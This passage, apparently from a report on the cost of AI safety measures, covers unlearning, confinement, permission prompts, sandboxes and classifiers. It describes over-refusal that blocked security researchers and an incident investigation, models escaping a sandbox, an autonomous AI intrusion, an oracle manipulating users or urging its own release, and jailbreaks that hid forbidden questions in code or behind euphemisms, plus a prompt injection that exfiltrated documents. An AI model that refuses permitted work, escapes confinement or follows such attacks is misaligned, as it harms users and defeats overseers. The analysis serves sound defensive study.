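Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict dangerous text badly, also ruined its other abilities. NPO, a more restrained version of gradient ascent, removed little dangerous knowledge and still lowered the model's general knowledge score by five points. RMU did much better than either, removing two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing on questions about dangerous knowledge without reducing its general knowledge. But removing more dangerous knowledge does reduce general knowledge. On Google's Gemma 4, RMU lowered the dangerous-knowledge score to 29.2%, close to guessing, and the general knowledge score fell from 74.3% to 70.0%.

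An average loss of four points can mean a far larger loss in biology. Jin and colleagues found that REX lowered general knowledge by 4.0 to 5.6 points on the three models. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss, so accuracy in those subjects must have fallen by roughly 15 to 28 points, while the other subjects lost less than 3. On Gemma 4, RMU did about as much damage to the same ten subjects, leaving accuracy at 60.4%, compared with 59.8% for REX.

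Some newer methods improve on RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method leads to lower scores than RMU on tests of dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, and slightly higher scores on general tests, in models with 8 billion and 34 billion parameters. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that removed knowledge can sometimes be recovered, and that filtering seems to be more durable than unlearning.

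### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Unlearning is difficult partly because dangerous and useful knowledge share the same parameters. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the two separate from the start of training. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, treating biology as the dangerous subject, and reserved a small part of the model for it. Training on articles labelled as biology could adjust only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

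The method tolerates labelling mistakes well, and these are the main weakness of filtering. Once the reserved parameters hold most of what the model knows about a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to adjust them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a separate experiment, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model retained only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about one million.

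The model needed about 5% or 6% more computing power for training to reach the same general performance. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it performed better than a model trained without articles on biology or those neighbouring subjects, but worse than one trained without only the biology articles. It performed worse in biology than either filtered model.

A developer can also keep the removable part and give only approved users access to it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. With filtering, it would have to train a separate model for each group of users. Roland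 and colleagues produced five versions of a model in one training run, at a fifth of the cost of five runs.

The loss in general ability was small. In a simpler test on children's stories, the modular model did as well on ordinary stories as an unrestricted model that had completed 94% of its training. Separately filtered models matched one that had completed 96%.

REX applies this idea to models that have already been pretrained. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from those that dangerous text activates most relative to ordinary text. During further training, dangerous text can change only the new experts, and ordinary text can change only the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light version of RMU to clean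 up any dangerous knowledge that remains.

Jin and colleagues emphasise how little the deletion reduces general knowledge. On Qwen3.5, it lowered the dangerous biology score from 80.8% to 32.4% and the general knowledge score from 80.1% to 77.2%, a loss of 2.9 points. But the model the developer started with scored 82.4% on general knowledge. Compared with that model, the public version scores 5.2 points lower, and the version with the extra experts, which approved users get, scores 2.3 points lower.

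Removing cybersecurity knowledge seemed to do less damage, lowering Qwen3.5's general knowledge score by 1.7 points. The drop may be small mainly because the test, MMLU, has few questions on computer security. On Gemma 4, removing cybersecurity knowledge cut the school maths score from 71.4% to 53.6%, although ordinary training afterwards restored most of it. General knowledge fell by about two points, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the drop in maths.

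### Why general ability can rebuild a specific skill

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the number of complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 to write exploits, and thinks the improvement probably came from general gains in capability. Writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, tracking how a program uses memory, planning several steps ahead and learning from failed attempts, all of which models practise in ordinary programming. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, because the skill that customers pay for also helps attackers.

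The dangerous skill can appear quite suddenly. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a model completes each step 60% of the time. It completes the whole attack only 8% of the time. If better general training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the whole attack 59% of the time, although it never practised attacks.

Suppose one of the five steps depends on an obscure fact the developer has filtered out, and the model can guess it 10% of the time. Even with 90% success on each of the other four steps, the whole attack succeeds less than 7% of the time. Withholding a fact can therefore limit a capable model when withholding practice does not, as long as the model can't work out the fact or look it up.

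O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction to explain why filtering works better against bioweapons knowledge than against offensive language. They suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove. A model can be rude without precise knowledge, so its rudeness doesn't come from any small set of documents. Cyberattack skill seems to lie in between, because it uses some specialised facts but also a lot of ordinary programming.

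Experiments with models of different sizes may seem to contradict the idea that general ability makes up for missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. Roland and colleagues found the same for both filtering and their removable modules, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size.

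But these comparisons mostly measured how well a model predicts text about a subject, which depends heavily on whether it was trained on such text. An unrestricted model also gains more from the extra training text as it grows, so a filtered model can fall further behind it while still becoming more capable. The models were also much too small to work through a hard scientific problem. Bostrom's worry about a system that infers other facts from peptide chemistry applies to far stronger reasoners, and these experiments can't show whether filtering would limit them as well.

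## Confining an AI system and limiting its tools

Filtering dangerous papers out of the training data achieves little if the model can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool retrieved it. Restricting what a system can access therefore helps keep the filtering effective. Such restrictions also work without filtering, since a system with no network connection can't send an email, regardless of its knowledge or goals.

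### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this kind of limit long before anyone built AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its job, but its owner may have written it to pass the data on. Wrong answers give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no trace.

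Lampson listed ways the data could get out. The program could keep the data until its owner next ran it, write the data to a file, or send it in a message. It could encode the data in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and reading from disk, so that another program on the same machine could decode a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last type a covert channel, because nobody had intended it to carry information.

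Forbidding a program to call any other program would stop it from leaking data, but Lampson considered this "quite impractical", because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak data. He proposed giving the program no memory between runs, confining every untrusted program it calls, and letting the customer decide what goes into each remaining channel. The operating system might have to slow the program down or add unnecessary disk activity to hide the program's real pattern of activity. This can be inefficient, so a customer might prefer to accept a leak but limit its rate.

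Whether a slow leak is acceptable depends on the size of the secret. A hypothetical program that leaks one bit per second would take about two minutes to leak a 128-bit encryption key, but a day to leak 1,800 words of text.

Lampson assumed that the customer could safely read the program's results. With an AI system, the reader may be the weak point.

### Systems that only answer questions

*Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines oracles, AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

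The argument that boxing an AI system barely reduces its usefulness relies on systems that only answer questions. People who want only answers lose little when the developer closes every channel except the one that carries them. People can also check some answers much more easily than they could have found them. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a very large number, but easy to check them by multiplying them together.

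Even so, answers affect the world through the people who act on them. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several of Bostrom's concerns. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or try to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Someone could also misuse an oracle that stayed confined and answered honestly.

Most current systems do more than answer questions, so closing a channel usually rules out some of their work.

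| What the developer closes or limits | Danger it reduces | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Sending out private data, attacking other computers, obeying hostile instructions on web pages | Searching for recent information, downloading software, sending email |
| Files | Reading passwords, deleting a user's work | Editing a project directly, so that the user has to copy material in and out |
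| Tools, such as running code | Damage to other programs and systems | Testing its own code, doing long calculations |
| Memory between sessions | Storing secrets or hostile instructions for later | Continuing a project without a fresh explanation each time |
| Length of run | Long series of actions that nobody checks | Large programming or research tasks |
| Who reads the output | Persuading or helping the wrong people | Most products for the general public |

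### Advisers and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action and keep the intelligence. Karnofsky expected such a "tool" to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

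Gwern replied that agents would outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. The slowest step in a process limits how much anyone can gain by speeding up the others, a rule known as Amdahl's law. In a hypothetical example, an AI system takes 60 minutes to plan a task and a person takes 10 minutes to check the plan and carry it out. Removing the person would save 14% of the total time, or 91% if a better system needed only one minute to plan. The restriction therefore causes a greater relative delay as the system improves.

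People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the humans contributed a lot at first. But Gwern reports that by about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because a human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to study, run an experiment or decide how long to work on a problem. And an agent can limit itself to giving advice, so in principle it can do at least as well as any tool. Gwern conceded that the agent must have enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. But the argument concerns only performance, and an agent's ability to refrain from acting gives little reassurance to a developer who doesn't trust it to do so.

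The claim about intelligence is only partly right for today's language models, which learn most of what they know by predicting a fixed collection of text, without taking any actions. The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are building agents because their users want them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company now routinely gives its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service. It would have rejected this a year earlier, but the access makes its developers more productive.

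An AI system used only as a tool may recommend its own release. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking such a system for the best plan that uses only the resources its controller has. The system is itself one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act.

### What tools add to a test score

The easiest way to measure how much usefulness a model loses when channels are closed is to test it with and without tools. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. The table combines results for Claude Mythos Preview from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's test of the model, with figures for Claude Opus 4.8 from All Things How and for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

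| Model (2026) | Without tools | With tools | Relative loss without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 29% |

DeepSeek's model scored higher with tools than Mythos Preview did without them, so taking tools away from Mythos Preview, the stronger model, would have put it behind DeepSeek's. Comparisons between companies are rough, however, because their tools and testing methods may differ.

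Some of Mythos Preview's gain may come from longer runs rather than from search and code, because with tools it could also work through up to three million tokens by condensing its earlier work at intervals. Answers copied from the web could also have inflated the score, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked answers wrong if the model had found them on such a site.

Confinement should also reduce an AI system's performance least on work like exams, because they require only short answers. Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line. A model without command-line access could do these tasks only by giving a person commands to type.

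### Asking permission

Developers can leave the tools in place and require a person to approve each use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally read files freely but asked before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

Users approve almost every command that Claude Code asks to run. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of about 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do seem to object when they have something substantial to judge.

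An experiment gives stronger evidence of carelessness. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

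The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to replace the prompts with an automatic check. Even so, the fall in refusals during a session fits the common complaint that repeated prompts make people pay less attention.

Anthropic says users must answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day but doesn't say how long they take. If each takes ten seconds, 200 prompts take 33 minutes. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones would spend 20 hours answering about 7,400 prompts for each one caught. At the 5% rate, it would take 56 hours. Reflexive approvals therefore reduce output almost as much as careful ones but hardly reduce the chance of harm.

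Approval prompts may increase risk, because annoyed users turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched to a mode that skips the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, the default for most individual users and small teams. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier would have allowed.

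The evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may do different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic also found that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but the most productive teams may have adopted it first.

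The classifier makes mistakes too. Even after Anthropic improved it, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research had designed to fool it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Limits set in advance

A sandbox restricts an agent to certain files and connections, so that nobody has to approve each action inside those limits. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the sandbox that Anthropic added to Claude Code in October 2025. The agent could read and change files in the user's project folder, but it had no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This firm limit made the agent more useful than the prompts had, because users could leave it to work.

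The remaining drawback is mostly maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new capability. For instance, an agent that needs to download a software library has to wait until a person allows the connection.

Sandboxes can also stop attacks that permission prompts and classifiers miss. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a set of instructions that included sending secret credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The classifiers were unlikely to flag the request because it came from the user. Blocking access to the credentials or to the outside address would have stopped the attack whatever the user asked.

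Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has stricter limits because most of its users can't judge whether a computer command is safe. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user selects. Users can let it only read a folder, or let it make changes but not delete files. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the machine, leaving inside only the code that the agent runs. The isolation also kept out customers' security software, which made the agent harder to monitor.

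One failure closely resembled Lampson's example of the bill. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its sandbox allowed that connection. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account through the same connection. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the credentials it issued for that session. This is a version of Lampson's rule that the customer should control what goes into a permitted channel.

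Sandboxes can also fail to contain the AI system itself. In July 2026, models being tested got out of a sandbox and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Between a sealed box and a free agent

A developer can also limit a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence while leaving the other two alone. A chess program can play brilliantly without supervision but can't do anything else. An oracle could be intelligent and know about every subject but be unable to act. A small office agent might do many simple chores by itself but fail at anything difficult. Which limit sacrifices the least usefulness depends on which of the three the job needs least.

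The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The first of ten principles in its companion report on AI agents is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The Consensus also disputes that such limits only make agents less useful. It describes worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adopting agents, which would mean that some customers will use an agent only if it is confined. Claude Code's sandbox is a small example of how limits can make people willing to give an agent more freedom.

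Yoshua Bengio, a member of the Consensus's steering committee, and colleagues proposed a more radical limit on autonomy in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, so unlike a boxed agent, it is supposed to have no goals that confinement would need to block. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate its own uncertainty.

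Gwern's economic argument applies to Scientist AI as an adviser, since people would still have to act on its answers. Bengio and his colleagues also suggested using the system to estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and to block the action if the risk is too high. The argument applies less to this use because the agent could work at full speed most of the time, as agents do in Claude Code's auto mode. But the 2025 paper described a design and did not show that a non-agentic system could judge a highly capable agent's actions accurately enough.

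An AI system's intelligence and speed also depend on its hardware, which could run at full speed until something seems wrong and a controller slows it down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated restricting the L2 cache of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. The L2 cache is a fast store of data that all the chip's processors share.

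Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% while the model was processing a prompt, but had little effect while it was generating an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly reduced performance during generation. The controls would add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), a negligible number for such a chip. After a change, performance settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

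This overhead is tiny when the controls are off. When they are on, an 80% cut in speed makes an hour's work take five hours, and legitimate work of the same kind on that chip slows just as much. If false alarms kept the controls on 1% of the time, the owner would lose about 0.8% of the chip's output. The slowdown would give people more time to investigate, but the model would keep all its knowledge and skills and could still finish a dangerous task if nobody stepped in. The controls also need a reliable signal of when to turn on, and Ma and colleagues leave detecting misbehaviour to other researchers.

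## Blocking some requests and some users

A developer can also leave a model's knowledge, skills and tools intact and control who may use them and for what. The developer then has to train only one model and can tighten or loosen the limits without changing it. The hard part is separating dangerous requests from harmless ones within seconds, for millions of people.

### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with safeguards on four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model), and the development of leading AI models. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model at the same price without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

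When a safeguard triggers in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app tells the user. Software companies that connect their own products to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and in those Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

A fallback is usually better for the user than a refusal, but in cybersecurity the difference can be small, because Opus 4.8 has safeguards too. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* describes a test in which Opus 4.8 had to reproduce known flaws in real software. It succeeded nearly 80% of the time without its safeguards and 1% of the time with them. Someone whose request falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 may therefore still get a refusal.

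For the first two days, users got no notice when Fable 5 limited its help with AI development, such as building the systems that train leading models or designing AI chips. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might take fewer precautions, although such limits also protect it from competition. Anthropic apologised for hiding the limits and by June 11 had replaced them with the same visible fallback it used for the other subjects.

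A limit does more harm when the developer hides it. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether to rephrase the question, try another model or give up. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the developer has a harder time correcting those errors.

### How the screen works

Fable 5's cybersecurity screen follows a design that Anthropic first built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which allowed explaining school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many examples of each kind, and the researchers used these to train two safety classifiers, one for users' requests and one for the model's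 answers.

Attackers found ways around this by exploiting the separation. Some scattered a forbidden question across a long piece of computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not processed the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a screen that checks the request and the answer together. It has two stages:

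1. A probe checks every exchange using the model's hidden states, the internal lists of numbers that RMU alters. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. It averages the scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model, trained as a classifier, checks the exchange and produces its own score. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If that is too high, the system blocks the answer.

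In a hypothetical case, the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, where anything above 0 counts as harmful. The weighted scores add up to 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the model continues its answer. The first stage can flag content readily because a false alarm there usually leads only to some extra computation.

The probe needs very little computation because the model has already calculated the hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion per token.

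The table compares the published costs of the two versions. The computing figure for the newer one comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | Up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
| Results against attacks | Refused over 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |

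The two-stage design accounts for only part of the lower refusal rate. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The 0.05% figure covers every query the two-stage system would have refused, including any that were harmful.

A successful attack can also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a graduate-level science exam using two disguises like those attackers use. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with the other. But they expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

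The 0.05% rate is per request and Fable 5's figure of under 5% is per session, so they can't be compared directly. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a session of 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one. A small error rate per request can therefore interrupt long agentic tasks fairly often. Fable 5's screens also covered much more than weapons, so a low error rate on that narrower subject is weak evidence about theirs.

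### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate screen blocks mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a screen blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change that ratio. If the screen instead blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, it would block about 500 of them, or roughly five for each harmful one.

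With a 1% misfire rate, the screen is still worth having if a harmful request does, on average, more than 105 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one. If a refusal does a user 10 units of harm, the threshold is about 1,050 units. If a fallback answer from a weaker model does only 2 units of harm, the threshold drops to about 210. A fallback therefore makes a cautious screen easier to justify, provided that the weaker model can't give an attacker much help.

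These calculations treat each request separately, but an attacker can try again. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 45 of them would have a 90% chance of getting through at least once. Partly for this reason, Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Business customers lose some privacy as a result, even if they never trigger a safeguard.

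### Biology at launch and after August

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block many probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. This margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The earlier release disrupted biologists the most and mainly benefited people in other fields.

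With earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block because it had become worried that skilled, well-funded groups might use the new model for advanced research. One of its tests shows how much the useful and dangerous abilities overlap. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease.

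Two of the three non-specialist pairs produced better plans than all three specialist pairs. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the ability to replace scarce expertise that makes a model useful to a crop scientist also makes it dangerous in the hands of a weapons maker.

On August 7, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. To build it, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

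Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If it did, most of the earlier fallbacks had affected requests that Anthropic considered harmless.

Readers can infer little about professional biologists from the 85% figure. If, hypothetically, 850 of 1,000 fallbacks came from patients and students and 150 from researchers, a new classifier that eliminated only the patients' and students' fallbacks would cut the total by 85% without helping any researchers.

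This may be close to what happened, since Fable 5 still falls back to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, for virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The company estimates that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, so the researchers still shut out may be losing some of the model's most valuable work.

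### Security researchers and the June suspension

Security researchers began complaining within a day of the launch. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who found that Fable 5 rejected anything loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking for "secure code" could trigger the fallback, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026). He thought the screen relied heavily on keywords, but he preferred that a developer start too strict and relax the limits later.

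People who hit a block are more likely to post about it, so we can't tell from these complaints how often the screen misfired. But the misfires hindered more than just security specialists. Any careful programmer may ask for secure code, and another user reported that even a request to review code set off the safeguards.

The screen was also effective at its main job, flagging 407 of 410 attempts when Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the test of turning browser flaws into attacks.

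The US government ordered the June 12 suspension after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can restrict only some users if it can tell who they are. Because Anthropic could not, the order also stopped the great majority of sessions, which had nothing to do with cybersecurity or biology.

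Peter Swire, a former adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Stokel-Walker that he believed the administration had wanted to block everyone all along and had used export controls as the available legal tool. He also warned that keeping the best defensive tools from allies could harm US security.

Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 security leaders asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it took a tool away from defenders while a Chinese developer filled the gap. The security expert Moussouris, who had advised on an international agreement about exports of weapons and dual-use technology, called the controls "heavy handed", according to CyberScoop. As an example of what defenders stood to lose, Stokel-Walker cites Mozilla, which had used an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws that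 it then fixed in its Firefox browser.

The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

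The stricter screen may have added very little safety. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. An attacker could get that kind of help elsewhere, while Fable 5's users faced the extra false alarms.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, and other tests found more worrying weaknesses. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one.

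The episode also shows how public alarm can make a developer more cautious than the danger requires. When safeguards have a wide safety margin, they also block harmless requests, and many successful bypasses will unlock only those. But if the government treats any bypass as a reason to withdraw the model, the developer has to prevent bypasses even for harmless requests. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. One proposed criterion is how much the bypass helps an attacker beyond what existing tools offer.

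The government also asked another company, OpenAI, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a rare documented case of safeguards hindering a defender during an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of computers over a weekend.

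Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack, work out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. The requests had to include large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' safeguards blocked them.

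Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

A better classifier might have helped, but this case is hard for any screen that judges only a request's content, because a record of an attack contains the attack. An investigator and an attacker may therefore send nearly the same text. Mattsson and colleagues' theorem covers the same difficulty, where a provider can't tell which side it is advising. The safeguards also did nothing to restrain this attacker, since no usage policy was limiting the model behind the intrusion, which Hugging Face hadn't yet identified.

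The disclosure doesn't say how much time Hugging Face lost to the blocked requests. The loss was probably modest, because Hugging Face specialises in open models and had the skills and hardware to run one. A hospital or a small company in the same position might have had no substitute ready. Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It also wrote that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

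Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that defenders in the middle of an attack can't rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code. He has a commercial interest in open models, but the problem he describes is real. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, cited the case as evidence that guardrails make American models less competitive.

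When Hugging Face switched to a model on its own machines, the developers lost its business and could no longer monitor how it used AI. That didn't matter with an honest user, but the same kind of screen can also push dangerous users towards unmonitored models.

### Exemptions for approved users

The content of a request often doesn't show whether it came from a defender or an attacker, so developers have begun to check who is asking. Anthropic runs several such programmes, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has a similar one for security work.

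| Programme | Who can get access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Selected organisations that defend important software and infrastructure | Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards |
| Cyber Verification Program | Approved security professionals | Claude models, including Opus 4.8, with fewer limits on security work |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Approved life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer limits on biology |
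| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Approved security users | OpenAI models with fewer limits on security work |

An exemption can be as specific as the restriction. In June, Anthropic announced plans to remove its biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones. A vaccine researcher has no need to attack computer networks, and keeping the cybersecurity safeguards limits the damage if someone steals the researcher's account. Virginia's gun licences for enslaved people on frontier plantations were similarly narrow.

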